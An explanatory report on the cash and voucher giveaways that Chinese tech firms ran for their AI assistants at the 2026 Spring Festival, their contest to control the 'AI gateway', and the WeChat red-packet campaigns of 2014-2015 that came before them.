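# China's 2026 Spring Festival giveaways and the contest for the AI gateway

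## The companies, the apps and the claims made in February 2026

In the weeks around the Lunar New Year of February 2026, four of China's largest technology companies gave cash, vouchers and prizes to people who used their artificial intelligence (AI) assistants. Alibaba promoted Qwen, Tencent promoted Yuanbao, ByteDance promoted Doubao and Baidu promoted Ernie. All four are chatbots like ChatGPT. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu announced budgets totaling 4.5 billion yuan (about 650 million US dollars), and ByteDance also gave away prizes during China's biggest television show of the year.

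The usual explanation in China for spending so much on free products is that the companies were competing for a *rukou*, or "entrance", which English-language coverage usually calls a gateway. An AI gateway is the assistant a person turns to first, which then chooses the services that meet the request. Someone who wants milk tea would ordinarily open a delivery app and pick a shop from the list. With a gateway, they tell an assistant to order tea, and the assistant picks the shop, or at least draws up the shortlist. Jiang and Deng, in *Chinese tech giants, from Alibaba to Tencent, race to dominate AI-powered digital gateways*, describe a race to own the "digital front door".

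China already has an older kind of gateway, the super-app, through which people message, pay, shop and use other companies' services. The two best known are WeChat, owned by Tencent, and Alipay, which began as Alibaba's payment service. The companies behind the new assistants promised that they would also work as AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps, such as placing an order, as well as answering questions. For example, an agent would find a film, book the seats and handle the payment, while a chatbot might only list three nearby cinemas.

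### The holiday and the red packet

Spring Festival is the Chinese name for the Lunar New Year, which began on 17 February in 2026. Hundreds of millions of people travel home for it and spend long hours on their phones, chatting, paying and trying things out. Lizzi Lee argues in Asia Society's *China 5*, a weekly briefing, that this makes the holiday the most valuable time of year for a company that wants to become people's default. Much of the country also watches the state broadcaster's Spring Festival Gala on New Year's Eve. Its audience peaked above 400 million on 16 February, according to official figures in Pekingnology (2026), a newsletter on Chinese affairs.

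Older relatives traditionally give cash in red paper envelopes at Lunar New Year, for luck. In this report, a "red packet" is a holiday gift of cash sent through an app. Tencent and Alibaba used red packets as early as 2014 to get people to set up mobile payment, and everyone involved in the 2026 campaigns knew about that precedent.

The Spring Festival also appealed to the companies because it is a family holiday, and older people were underrepresented among AI users. The China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC) is the official body that surveys Chinese internet use. Its 57th statistical report, *第 57 次中国互联网络发展状况统计报告* (2026), found that people aged 60 and over make up 15.4 per cent of internet users but only 5.1 per cent of those who use generative AI, meaning software that produces text, images and other content on request. The companies particularly wanted to reach older people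 and residents of smaller cities, according to Caixin's *China’s Tech Giants Wage Lunar New Year Subsidy War to Win AI Users* (2026).

### Four companies with different things to protect

Tencent owns WeChat, the app in which a large part of Chinese daily life takes place. Tencent's assistant, Yuanbao, connects to WeChat and runs partly on models from another company, DeepSeek. Tencent's position is in some ways the most awkward of the four, because a successful gateway from another company would come between users and WeChat, and a successful Yuanbao might draw people away from the app too.

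Alibaba's strength is shopping. It owns the marketplace Taobao, the travel site Fliggy, the ticket seller Damai and the supermarket chain Freshippo, and it works closely with Alipay. Qwen (Qianwen in Chinese) is the name of Alibaba's family of AI models and, since a rebranding in November 2025, of its consumer assistant. According to Caixin (2026), the Qwen team prepared for the holiday by connecting the assistant to Taobao, Fliggy and other Alibaba services on 15 January 2026, so a request typed into Qwen could now lead to a sale for Alibaba.

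ByteDance, which owns TikTok and its Chinese counterpart Douyin, had China's most popular AI assistant, Doubao, launched in August 2023. Two years later, Chow reported in *ByteDance chatbot Doubao still China's most popular AI app*, Doubao had 157 million monthly users and was still growing, while DeepSeek's chatbot was losing ground.

Baidu runs China's dominant search engine and was the first of the four to enter this market. It released Ernie in March 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, but soon faced competition from Alibaba and ByteDance (Fortune, 2025). Baidu built Ernie into its search app, so its user numbers are hard to compare with the others'. Pekingnology points out that the reported 202 million monthly users are people who pressed the Ernie button while using Baidu search. They are already counted among the search app's 700 million or so monthly users.

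### The market before the holiday

Companies and analysts measure these apps by the number of users active in a day (DAU), a week (WAU) or a month (MAU). Each person counts once per period, however often they open the app. A giveaway can therefore raise MAU even if the new users don't stay. If 30 million new people open an app on 6 February to collect a voucher and never come back, DAU jumps that day and drops the next. MAU for February still includes all 30 million, and the loss doesn't appear in MAU until March.

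The best picture of the field before the money arrived comes from QuestMobile, a Chinese firm that tracks app use. For the week of 8 to 14 December 2025 it counted these weekly users:

| Assistant | Company | Weekly users |
|---|---|---|
| Doubao | ByteDance | 155 million |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | 81.6 million |
| Yuanbao | Tencent | 20.8 million |
| Qwen | Alibaba | 8.7 million |

KrASIA's *Doubao tops China's AI app rankings* (2025) puts AQ, a health assistant from Alibaba's affiliate Ant Group, in fourth place, between Yuanbao and Qwen. A table like this one covers AI-native apps, which are stand-alone apps built around an AI assistant, so Ernie's search users do not belong in it.

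Doubao had almost eighteen times as many weekly users as Qwen and more than seven times as many as Yuanbao, but the cash budgets were in the reverse order. Alibaba, which owns Qwen, pledged three billion yuan, and Tencent, which owns Yuanbao, pledged one billion. By 2 February, when both had published their giveaways, Doubao's owner ByteDance had not announced a cash giveaway. The largest pledges therefore came from companies that were strong in shopping or messaging and weak in AI apps, which looks at least as much like fear of being left out as like confidence in a new product.

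The field looks rather different when measured by monthly users. Caixin (2026) put Yuanbao at nearly 33 million in September 2025 and Qwen at more than 30 million by late January, which would make them nearly equal. The comparison is rough because the dates differ and Qwen was growing, but it shows that a claim about "users" means little without the period over which they were counted.

CNNIC's national figures use a still looser measure, counting anyone who has used a generative AI product in the past six months. By that measure, China had 515 million users in June 2025, twice as many as six months earlier, according to Xinhua's *China's generative AI users double to 515 mln* (2025). By December 2025 it had 602 million, or 42.8 per cent of the population. The first half of 2025 added 266 million users and the second half 87 million, so growth was slowing before the giveaways began. The June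 2026 count was more than 700 million, according to Xinhua's *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026). The half-year that included the holiday therefore added around 100 million users, slightly more than the previous half-year but far fewer than the first half of 2025.

In CNNIC's December survey, 76 per cent of users turned to generative AI for answers, 47.8 per cent to make or edit pictures and video, and 37.6 per cent to work on text. Only 30.6 per cent named help with daily life, the category closest to what an agent is for, and even that could mean finding a recipe rather than making a booking. Users of AI-native apps spent 143 minutes a month in them, less than five minutes a day, while the average internet user in China is online for 32.5 hours a week.

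### The campaigns in order

Baidu and Tencent announced their giveaways on Sunday 25 January. The dates below come mainly from Caixin and Pekingnology. TRT World (2026) reported WeChat's block on Qwen's links, and Deep News' *Qianwen Extends Free Service by Three Days* covered the second round of Qwen vouchers.

- **26 January:** Baidu starts its Ernie campaign.
- **1 February:** Tencent starts giving out red packets through Yuanbao.
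- **2 February:** Alibaba announces its campaign for Qwen.
- **6 February:** Alibaba releases the first Qwen vouchers, and the rush of orders crashes the app.
- **6 February:** WeChat blocks the links through which people were sharing Qwen vouchers.
- **14 February:** China's market regulator summons seven platform companies and warns them against "excessive competition".
- **14 February:** Alibaba offers each Qwen user ten more vouchers, valid for a wider range of purchases.
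- **16 February:** ByteDance promotes Doubao throughout the Spring Festival Gala.
- **17 February:** New Year's Day. Tencent's campaign ends, and Alibaba says that it will extend its promotions.
- **3 March:** The last of Qwen's holiday vouchers.

Accounts give different end dates for the Qwen campaign because Alibaba kept extending it. Baidu's campaign ran the longest, to 12 March, and attracted the least attention.

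### What Xinhua wrote

Xinhua, the state news agency, published *China's tech giants jockey for super AI gateways in festival offensive* (2026) on 3 February, two days after Tencent began giving out red packets and before Alibaba issued its vouchers. The article describes a race for users' attention and, beyond that, for control of the next-generation AI gateway. It says the companies were betting that 2026 would be the year in which agents turned "from novelties into indispensable daily tools".

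Xinhua's example of such a tool was Qwen. A user writes that they would like to see a film nearby, and the assistant recommends a cinema, books through Taopiaopiao, Alibaba's film-ticket service, and takes payment through Alipay, all in one conversation. Xinhua compared the contest to the fight over mobile payment more than a decade earlier, except that companies would now be competing to handle the whole errand, from the first request to the payment.

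Two experts gave reasons why the contest could matter so much. Chen Jianguang, a partner at the consultancy EY, expected phone agents to do tasks without anyone opening an app, so that ordinary apps would "gradually fade into the background". Sang Jitao, a professor at Beijing Jiaotong University, said an agent would become "the new gatekeeper of user access" if it controlled traffic distribution, which means deciding which shop, service or piece of content a user is sent to.

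Both experts, though, were talking about agents that are part of the phone. Sang was describing an agent in the operating system, the software that runs the device and every app on it. The products offered that February were apps. An app needs permission from the phone and from other apps, and three days later WeChat showed how quickly another app could refuse it. The experts may still be right about where things are heading, but their remarks are weaker evidence of what a company could gain by giving away milk-tea vouchers.

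Xinhua cautioned that paying for user growth does not by itself secure a lasting advantage, citing as proof DeepSeek, whose chatbot had become prominent around the previous year's holiday. It said long-term success would depend on real innovation and on gains in efficiency that people could feel. This is sensible, but a brilliant debut evidently isn't enough to keep users either. DeepSeek was losing market share by August 2025 and had about half of Doubao's weekly users by December.

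Pony Ma, chairman and chief executive of Tencent, which was itself competing, doubted that users wanted a single "AI suite" for everything and called for an ecosystem that fits individual needs and respects privacy. Ma had an obvious interest in saying so, since a single assistant for everything would threaten WeChat first. His alternative is still a real possibility. People might settle into using one assistant for homework, another for shopping and a third inside their messages, which would leave no single gateway for a company to own.

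### Three claims

The coverage of that month bundles together three claims that can come apart.

The most basic claim is that there is a gateway to control, and that the company whose assistant people turn to first will decide where their orders go. This could be wrong even if every assistant succeeds as a product. People may divide their requests among several assistants, as Ma's remark suggests, and the owners of shops, payment systems and super-apps may block rivals' assistants.

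Another bet was that agents would become everyday tools in 2026. Orders placed during the campaigns are poor evidence for this, because people could use the vouchers only by ordering inside Qwen's chat box. In The Star's *Tech giants in massive Spring Festival push* (2026), Pan Helin, who sits on an expert committee under China's industry ministry, suggests a better test by asking whether people will still order drinks or plan trips through AI "when there are no discounts". CNNIC's figures give a rough baseline, and they had changed little by the summer. In June 2026 the share of users who went to generative AI for answers was again 76 per cent. People could name several uses, so this does not rule out a rise in errands.

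The boldest claim is that the holiday was a turning point. An analyst quoted in Semafor's *China’s AI industry gears up for pivotal week* (2026) likened the fight to the Battle of Midway, the 1942 naval battle that turned the Pacific war, and thought that the losers "might lose the entire future". For the claim to be true, the events of those few weeks would have to change the order of December 2025, when Doubao was far ahead and Qwen far behind, and the new order would have to last after the vouchers ran out. Growth in the apps alone would not be enough, because the market was growing anyway.

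## Why companies pay to be where a request starts

Companies believe the gateway is worth controlling because WeChat and Alipay have earned money for years from being the apps people open first. The owners of the new assistants hope to do the same.

Suppose someone at work opens a super-app and searches for noodles for lunch. The app lists a dozen restaurants, and they pick one and pay without leaving the app. The app's owner can earn money at almost every step without cooking or delivering anything. The restaurant may already have bought an advertisement near the top of the list, and it may pay a commission, which is a share of the price. It also pays a small fee to process the customer's payment. The owner learns what the customer searched for, ignored and bought, which helps it sell more advertisements and decide which restaurants to show next time.

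The company that owns the start of this chain has power over the rest of it. A restaurant can't sell to people who never see its name, so it will pay to appear in the app. A payment company earns no fee if the app offers only its owner's payment service. Asia Society likewise expects that the company with the default AI assistant would control the earnings further down the chain, as well as data on users' behavior that it could use to improve its models.

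### What the position earns today

Alibaba publishes the clearest figure for what this position earns. Its "customer management revenue" consists mainly of the advertising and commissions that merchants pay on its shopping sites, Taobao and Tmall. In the quarter to June 2026 this revenue was 82.5 billion yuan, about 31 per cent of the group's total, according to Alibaba's *Announcement of the June Quarter 2026 Results* (2026). It had grown by 10 per cent in the September quarter of 2025, which Alibaba attributed mainly to a higher take rate, the share of each sale that the platform keeps. A platform can raise its take rate when merchants have no cheaper way to reach the same shoppers. But growth has since stalled. The June 2026 figure was 7 per cent lower than a year earlier, or 1 per cent higher excluding subsidies that Alibaba now deducts from revenue.

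Tencent's figures are harder to interpret because they combine WeChat with other businesses. For the same June quarter, Tencent's *Announcement of the Results* (2026) reports 43.6 billion yuan for advertising and 60.3 billion for financial and business services. The second category covers payments, loans and wealth management, as well as cloud computing. WeChat and Weixin, its version for mainland China, together had 1.44 billion monthly accounts.

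Tencent offers merchants what it calls a closed loop inside WeChat, where they can open a shop, buy advertisements to bring people to it, and take payments. In its 2025 results, published in Utusan's *AI Strengthened Existing Core Businesses* (2026), Tencent also reported higher fees from sales in these shops. According to the investment manager Walter Scott's *Tencent Holdings*, WeChat Pay earns most of its revenue from fees on more than a billion transactions a day and from charges for withdrawing money and repaying credit cards. Tencent's advertising brought in 145 billion yuan in 2025, according to The Standard's *Tencent profit rises 16pc to 2248b yuan in 2025*. That is about 102 yuan per WeChat account, although some of the advertisements ran in Tencent's other apps.

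Alipay belongs to Ant Group, and Alibaba owns a third of Ant. Analysts estimate Ant's profit from the share that Alibaba reports. They put it at 8.3 billion yuan in the second quarter of 2025 (Bloomberg, *Jack Ma-Backed Ant’s Profit Grew 10% After AI, Global Expansion*, 2025) and 1.2 billion in the third (Bloomberg, *Jack Ma-Backed Ant’s Profit Fell 91% on AI Spending, Fair Value*, 2026). Spending on AI and health care and a fall in the value of Ant's investments caused the drop, so these profits are a poor measure of what Alipay earns from being where users start their requests.

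In the prospectus for its 2020 share sale, which regulators stopped, Ant reported that lending had brought in about 39 per cent of its revenue in the first half of that year and payments about 36 per cent. People came to Alipay to pay, and Ant earned more from lending to them than from handling their payments. Regulators then forced Ant to reorganize, and Fintech News Hong Kong describes it as still looking for new sources of revenue. A gateway's revenue therefore depends partly on what the government lets its owner sell.

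The holiday budgets look small next to these sums. Alibaba's three billion yuan equals a little over three days of its customer management revenue, and Tencent's one billion equals about two days of its advertising revenue. If a rival's assistant took 1 per cent of Alibaba's customer management revenue for a year, Alibaba would lose more than it pledged for the campaign. So a company could sensibly pay for the vouchers as a kind of insurance, even if it doubted that any assistant would become a gateway.

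### What changes when an assistant chooses

When a super-app lists twenty restaurants, the eighth still gets some orders from people who scroll down or remember its name. If an assistant names only one restaurant, the other nineteen get none. Merchants would therefore have reason to pay more for the assistant's recommendation than for a place on a list.

The owner can't sell recommendations as freely as it sells places on a list, though. People recognize most advertisements and can scroll past them, but if an assistant recommends a shop because the shop paid, the user has to trust that it is also a good choice. A user who then finds the same milk tea next door for five yuan less may go back to choosing for themselves. Quietly favoring its own services is safer for the owner, since users are less likely to notice.

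The apps that carry out the request also lose direct contact with their customers. When people open a cinema app, its owner can show them other films, sell them popcorn and show them adverts. If an assistant makes the booking, the cinema app still sells the ticket, but the customer never sees the app. The assistant's owner could then switch to a cheaper supplier without the customer minding or even noticing.

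If Chen Jianguang's prediction in Xinhua is right, the same will happen to apps in general. According to Sang Jitao, the winner would be whoever controls the agent in the operating system. That agent would come with the phone and be available on every screen, and users wouldn't have to remember to open it. The assistants of February 2026 had none of these advantages, which is one reason their owners had to pay people to open them. Chen's prediction depends on suppliers cooperating. A small restaurant would probably accept orders from anyone, but a company with loyal customers has good reason to refuse an agent that might come between it and those customers.

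Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, and chief executive, Eddie Wu, hold a view close to Chen's. In the company's *Fiscal Year 2026 Annual Report* (2026), they tell shareholders that agents will increasingly be the "primary interface between humans and the digital world". If they are right, Alibaba may lose some advertising revenue. Part of its customer management revenue depends on people seeing advertisements as they browse Taobao, and a shopper who asks Qwen for a kettle and buys the one it suggests doesn't browse. Alibaba therefore gains only if Qwen also brings in purchases that Taobao would not have had.

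### A payback example

Whether a giveaway pays depends on what a user is worth after the vouchers run out. In an invented example, a company spends 40 yuan to win one lasting user, who then places two 30-yuan orders a month. The company keeps a 3 per cent commission.

- Income per user: 2 × 30 × 0.03 = 1.8 yuan a month, or 21.6 yuan a year
- Payback time: 40 ÷ 21.6 = about 1.9 years

This is before the company has paid for any computing.

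The 40 yuan figure assumes a retention rate, the share of new users who still use the app later. If the company pays 10 yuan for each person who tries the app and one in four stays, each lasting user costs 40 yuan. That cost falls to 20 yuan if half of them stay and rises to 100 yuan if one in ten does. Computing also has a large effect, because the company pays for it out of 1.8 yuan a month. The table gives the payback time in years for different retention rates and computing costs per user.

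| Share who stay | Cost per lasting user | No computing cost | 0.5 yuan a month | 1 yuan a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 yuan | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| 25% | 40 yuan | 1.9 | 2.6 | 4.2 |
| 10% | 100 yuan | 4.6 | 6.4 | 10.4 |

If computing costs 1.8 yuan a month, the company never gets its money back, however many people stay.

Even lasting users leave eventually. In the earlier example of the 40-yuan user with no computing cost, if 3 per cent of such users leave every month, payback takes about three years instead of 1.9. If 5 per cent leave, the company collects only 36 yuan from the average user and loses money on the campaign. Alibaba reported that by the summer of 2026, 250 million people had had their first AI shopping experience through Qwen. That figure counts people who tried the app, but the commission that repays the 40 yuan has to come from those who kept ordering.

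The example also counts every order as new business. If the user would have placed half of the orders on the company's own shopping site anyway, the extra income halves and payback takes 3.7 years. But the example leaves out advertising. If the assistant brought in 20 yuan of advertising per user each year, about a fifth of Tencent's revenue per WeChat account, payback would take slightly less than a year. Advertising could easily matter more than commission, but it could also make users lose trust in the assistant.

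Computing costs may be the hardest part of the calculation. A super-app spends almost nothing to show someone a list of restaurants, while a long conversation with an assistant uses expensive chips and may not lead to an order. CNNIC's surveys found that most people were using AI to get answers, which bring in no commission.

Alibaba's AI Labs and Applications unit, which includes Qwen, lost 13.9 billion yuan in the June quarter of 2026, up from 3.2 billion a year earlier. Alibaba blamed investment in AI and the Qwen app's higher cost of inference (running a trained model to answer requests), but didn't say how much each contributed. Tencent reported an adjusted operating profit of 75.6 billion yuan for the same quarter and calculated that it would have been 86.1 billion without its new AI products.

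In the quarter that included Spring Festival, Alibaba's adjusted net income fell to 86 million yuan from 29.8 billion a year before, according to Caixin's *Spending on AI, New Businesses Eats Into Profits of China’s Tech Giants* (2026). Even if Alibaba spent its entire three billion yuan voucher budget in that quarter, the vouchers would account for only about a tenth of the fall.

### What each company has to lose

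For Alibaba, the reason is shopping. Its e-commerce business made an adjusted operating profit of 39.7 billion yuan in the June quarter of 2026, while losses in other units reduced the group's total to 27.3 billion. The AI Labs and Applications unit's revenue would hardly justify a three-billion-yuan campaign by itself. It was only 4.4 billion yuan in the September quarter, out of 271.5 billion for the group, according to 证券时报's *股价巨震，阿里业绩出炉，AI、算力业务爆发* (2026).

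Alibaba could lose a sale when a shopper asks Doubao for a winter coat and Doubao sends them to a shop on Douyin. Alibaba describes Qwen's links to Taobao as a way to reach more customers for its shopping business. In May 2026 it also put a Qwen shopping assistant inside the Taobao app, so people who prefer to start in Taobao can use Qwen there.

Tencent's social network, WeChat, is fairly safe from other companies' AI assistants, since people use it because their friends and relatives do. WeChat's mini-programs, small apps that run inside it without separate installation, are more exposed. When people order coffee through a café's mini-program, they order and pay inside WeChat. If they ask another company's assistant for coffee instead, WeChat may lose both the order and the payment.

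Tencent relied on Yuanbao in February, but it has since begun to build an agent called Xiaowei into WeChat itself. It started a small test in the summer of 2026. By November it had widened the test and was connecting Xiaowei more closely to mini-programs and WeChat's shops to encourage purchases, according to Tencent's Chinese-language results, *截至二零二六年九月三十日止三个月及九个月业绩公布* (2026). The same results imply that Tencent's new AI products, which also include tools for office work and coding, reduced its adjusted operating profit by 15.2 billion yuan in the September quarter, about fifteen times its holiday budget.

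ByteDance sells advertisements and goods alongside the videos on Douyin. Someone who asks an AI assistant for running shoes may never see the video that would have sold them a pair. If shoppers turn to assistants, ByteDance can keep them as customers through its own, Doubao. The company also had less need than its rivals to attract users with cash, because it could send people from Douyin to Doubao. Asia Society credits Douyin with part of Doubao's lead.

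Baidu could lose money even if its own assistant wins, whereas the other three companies mainly fear a rival's assistant. Baidu's search engine is also a gateway, and it earns money by selling places on the results page. If an assistant answers the question, fewer people look at that page. Baidu reported that its online marketing revenue fell by 18 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, well before the giveaways. Adding Ernie to the search app may persuade people to stay, but it also gives them a reason to skip the advertisements.

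### How easily people can leave

All these plans assume that people will stick with an assistant once they have it. There is good evidence that people stick with search engines. In his 2024 antitrust ruling against Google, the American judge Amit Mehta found that the company paid more than 26 billion dollars in 2021 to be the default search engine in browsers and on phones. Google was already the market leader and free to use, so it was paying largely for people's habit of leaving their settings alone.

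Hunt Allcott and colleagues studied that habit in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2025), an experiment with desktop search users in the United States. When the researchers made Google users choose a search engine, the share of Microsoft's Bing rose by only 1.1 percentage points. They paid other Google users to try Bing for two weeks, and 33 per cent of those who accepted wanted to keep it afterwards. They also switched some people's default to Bing, and many never switched back, apparently out of inattention.

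The paid trial resembles a holiday giveaway, but it is stronger evidence for Sang's point about the operating system than evidence that the giveaways work. People in the experiment used Bing for two weeks, while someone can spend a milk-tea voucher in a few minutes. A browser also has only one default search engine, whereas a phone can hold Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao side by side, and a voucher doesn't make any of them the default.

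The standard economic explanation for generous offers to new customers doesn't fit AI assistants well. *Coordination and Lock-In* (2007), a survey by Joseph Farrell and Paul Klemperer, describes how firms attract customers with bargains, then charge them more once they are locked in. This makes sense only if customers find it hard to switch. Changing assistants is very easy because the apps are free, they all take requests in ordinary language, and users don't have to persuade their families to move with them, as they would if they left WeChat.

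A gateway also weakens if people keep their old assistant and add another. Mark Armstrong's *Competition in Two-Sided Markets* (2006) analyzes markets in which each customer uses a single platform while merchants join several. Each platform then controls the only route to its customers, so it spends heavily to attract them and recovers the money from merchants. This is roughly what the companies hope for. But if customers use several assistants, a merchant can reach the same person through any of them and has less reason to pay a high commission.

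The trade publication Inside Retail compares the giveaways to the early subsidy wars in ride-hailing, which isn't an encouraging precedent. Passengers in China could keep both Uber and its local rival Didi on their phones and take whichever was cheaper. Uber lost a lot of money and sold its Chinese business to Didi in 2016.

The best argument for the companies is that an assistant becomes harder to leave as people use it. It may remember a user's peanut allergy and office address, have permission to pay, and connect to services that a rival can't reach. These ties vary in strength. A user can tell a new assistant about a peanut allergy in one sentence, so memory probably matters less to someone ordering lunch than to someone who has discussed their health with the same assistant for a year. Stored payment details tie people to Alipay or WeChat Pay more than to any assistant, and most people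 who shop online in China already have at least one of them.

Linked services seem to give users the strongest reason to stay. 程 (2026) reported in *连续13个季度三位数增长，阿里AI商业化进入收获期* that by November 2026 Qwen was offering help in more than 20 areas, including shopping, travel and study. A start-up might build an equally good chatbot but couldn't build another Taobao. In Inside Retail, Jacob Cooke, who runs the consultancy WPIC, similarly expected users to stay with companies that combined their promotions with useful products and connected services.

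If Cooke is right, though, much of what keeps people using Qwen comes from Taobao and Alipay, and the vouchers let Alibaba introduce people to links it already owned. Those links may keep customers who have started ordering through an assistant, but they don't explain why people first open one, since Doubao was far ahead in December 2025, before Alibaba had connected Qwen to its shops.

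## How earlier red packets built payment habits

The companies had some reason to think a holiday gift could get people to try a new service, because Tencent had already done this with WeChat Pay. Tencent launched WeChat Pay in August 2013, about nine years after Alipay appeared. By the Spring Festival of 2014, Alipay had 300 million registered users, according to an article on the website of Tongji University (2021). Hundreds of millions of people chatted on WeChat, but few had linked a bank card to it.

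### A gift that needed a bank card

Tencent added red packets to WeChat in January 2014, a few days before the holiday. A user could send one to a single friend or put money into a group chat, where WeChat split it at random among the first people to tap. Suppose an uncle puts 50 yuan into a family group of twelve and lets five people win. A cousin might get 23 yuan and a grandmother 0.4 yuan, while relatives who tapped too late get nothing and ask for another round.

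To send a red packet, users had to link a bank card to WeChat, according to Caixin's *Tencent, Alibaba Take Their Rivalry to the Giving of Virtual Hongbao* (2016). Recipients could open a small packet without a card, and the money went into their WeChat balance. But they had to link a card to move the money to their bank or to receive a packet above a certain size, according to TechNode's *WeChat Payment Clear Winner in Tencent Alibaba Digital Lucky Money War* (2015). Once linked, the card worked for every later payment in WeChat. Tencent benefited just as much when recipients left the money in their WeChat balance. South China Morning Post's *WeChat red envelopes help drive online payments use in China* describes how they could spend it on film tickets, train tickets or taxis.

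On New Year's Eve, 4.82 million people took part and the average packet held only 10.7 yuan, according to TechNode's *Approaching 5 Million WeChat Users Participated in the Lucky Money Game* (2014). Over the seven-day holiday, people claimed about 40 million packets, and more than 8 million opened WeChat Pay and linked a card, Pekingnology reports. At that average, the 40 million packets would have held about 430 million yuan, most of it from the users who sent them. Alipay responded the same week with red packets worth 200 million yuan.

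Eight million people was only about 2 per cent of WeChat's monthly accounts, but Alibaba was alarmed. Its founder, Jack Ma, compared the red packets to the attack on Pearl Harbor. Tencent had moved from messaging into payment and commerce, where Alibaba was strongest, as the business school IMD explains in *The red envelope war*.

The military comparisons caught on. On 5 February 2015 the newspaper China Trade News described Alipay's new red packets as an attempt to win the Battle of Midway, which Semafor's analyst also mentioned in 2026. *A Super Bowl for Chinese tech companies* (Chen, 2019) connects Jack Ma's remark with the 2015 Gala, but China Trade News had printed the remark almost two weeks before the Gala.

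### The 2015 Gala and the 200 million cards

Tencent paid 53 million yuan to work with the 2015 Spring Festival Gala. At set moments the hosts told viewers to shake their phones, and WeChat gave some of them cash or a coupon. People shook their phones 11 billion times that night, with a peak of 810 million shakes in a minute. They won 500 million yuan in cash and coupons from businesses such as JD.com, Huawei and Haier, according to TechNode. These companies wanted the exposure, and China Trade News cites press reports that WeChat asked each brand for at least 50 million yuan. Tencent may therefore have funded little of the giveaway.

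The best-known claim about the campaign is that more than 200 million people linked bank cards to WeChat in two days. Chen repeats it and adds that Alibaba had taken over eight years to reach that point. *Games, Memes, and Giveaways* (Chan and Segal, 2020), written for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, also gives the figure. TechNode reported it as a rumour as early as 27 February 2015 and noted that WeChat denied having disclosed it.

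Tencent's own filings make the claim very hard to believe. Its *Annual Report 2014*, signed a month after the Gala, reports more than 100 million accounts with linked cards across WeChat Pay and QQ Wallet, the payment service in Tencent's older messaging app. When an analyst asked in May for a post-holiday update, management said only that the campaign had added "meaningfully" to the number, according to Tencent's *Q1 FY2015 Earnings Call Transcript* (2015). Tencent later reported that the total had passed 200 million in September.

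Tencent's two payment services took until autumn 2015 to reach 200 million accounts, including those of everyone who had linked a card before the Gala. They gained roughly 100 million accounts between the end of 2014 and September 2015, an unknown share of them because of the holiday. The rumour was about bank accounts, while Tencent counted users' accounts, and one person can link several cards. But for both figures to be right, new users would have had to link an average of two or more cards each.

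Some accounts make even larger claims. China Internet Watch reports that WeChat Pay grew from less than 8 million users to over 300 million with the 2015 Gala, and the article on Tongji University's website says it passed 300 million a few months after the 2014 holiday. Neither claim fits a total of little more than 100 million in early 2015. Growth was certainly fast, since an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies put WeChat Pay above 400 million users in 2016. But it took many months, so a single holiday may not bring similar growth to an AI assistant.

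### Whether people kept paying

The better evidence for WeChat's success comes from the months after the holiday. Liu (2015), in *中秋微信红包收发总量达22亿个创新高 超过除夕两倍*, reported these totals from Tencent:

| Day | WeChat red packets |
|---|---|
| New Year's Eve 2014 | 16 million |
| New Year's Eve 2015 | 1 billion |
| 20 May 2015, an online lovers' day | 400 million |
| Qixi, the traditional lovers' festival, 2015 | 1.4 billion |
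| Mid-Autumn Festival 2015 | 2.2 billion |

By September people were sending more than twice as many red packets in a day as on the night of the Gala, without hosts telling them to pick up their phones. The table covers only special occasions, so it doesn't show what happened on ordinary days. But a survey covered by Liu (2016), in *微信红包猴年春节总收发321亿次*, found that 75.5 per cent of people who used online red packets also did so outside holidays. This figure leaves out anyone who had already stopped using them, so it isn't a retention rate.

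The users were also fairly young. People aged 18 to 40 accounted for 83 per cent of the red packets at the 2015 Mid-Autumn Festival. WeChat's success is therefore weak evidence that a holiday gift can win over the older people the AI companies wanted to attract in 2026.

Tencent's *Annual Report 2015* shows that monthly users of its mobile payment services grew more than sevenfold that year. The number of accounts with linked cards had only about doubled by September. Many people had probably linked a card in 2014 but left it unused until they found something to pay for.

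Tencent also withdrew WeChat from the holiday giveaways in 2017, according to Finet (2019), a financial news site. By then it hardly needed them to build the payment habit. Over six days at the 2016 Lunar New Year, people had exchanged more than 32 billion red packets through WeChat, about ten times as many as the year before.

### What else changed the market

In 2017 Alipay had 51.8 per cent of mobile payments and Tenpay, the Tencent business behind WeChat Pay, had 38.3 per cent, according to Wen Hui Bao (2017). Tencent's service had barely started in 2014, and in February 2015 commentators in China Trade News doubted that red packets would change the balance between the payment services. Other companies together had about a tenth of the market in 2017, and 7.5 per cent by the third quarter of 2018.

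Red packets explain only part of the growth in Tencent's payment accounts. The first holiday campaign brought in about 8 million of the roughly 100 million accounts Tencent had by the end of 2014. Most of the rest came in the following months, when people were still sending red packets but also had other reasons to link a card.

When the first red packets went out in early 2014, Tencent was also subsidizing people who booked taxis and paid through WeChat. The subsidies gave people who had linked a bank card for a red packet a reason to keep using it. In the first quarter of 2015 Tencent's marketing costs fell by 29 per cent from a year earlier, to 1.3 billion yuan, mainly because it had cut the taxi subsidies. The fall was about half a billion yuan, as much as the whole Gala giveaway.

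Tencent also worked to give people more places to pay. It bought stakes in the retailer JD.com, the restaurant guide Dianping and the taxi app Didi, and sent WeChat users to JD.com's shop. On the May 2015 call, management described payment as a two-sided platform in which shops and users attract each other. It said the number of linked cards had kept growing after the holiday partly because more merchants were accepting WeChat Pay.

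WeChat was also growing quickly, from 355 million monthly active accounts at the end of 2013 to 697 million two years later. Even if the share of users with a linked card had stayed the same, the number of WeChat Pay users would have nearly doubled.

Alipay was doing much the same in shops. About 20,000 merchants joined its December 2014 discounts for customers who paid by scanning a code, and it then signed up 500 agents to recruit more. Wen Hui Bao describes walls covered in the two companies' payment codes by 2017. That growth in shops probably explains how Alipay kept its lead even though WeChat's red packets were more popular.

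No one can say exactly how much each of these causes contributed. The red packet seems to have got people to hand over their card details, which new payment services usually struggle to do. But it couldn't have made WeChat Pay an everyday tool if people hadn't also been able to use it for taxis and in shops.

### The later sponsors

The price of partnering with the Gala rose once other companies had seen what Tencent got for 53 million yuan, and the broadcaster began to collect some of the gain that Tencent had kept for itself. Alibaba paid 269 million yuan to promote Alipay at the 2016 Gala, about five times Tencent's fee, and more than 300 million in each of the next two years, according to Chen. Alipay remained the partner in 2017, and Alibaba's shopping site Taobao took over in 2018, when it also gave away 600 million yuan in red packets.

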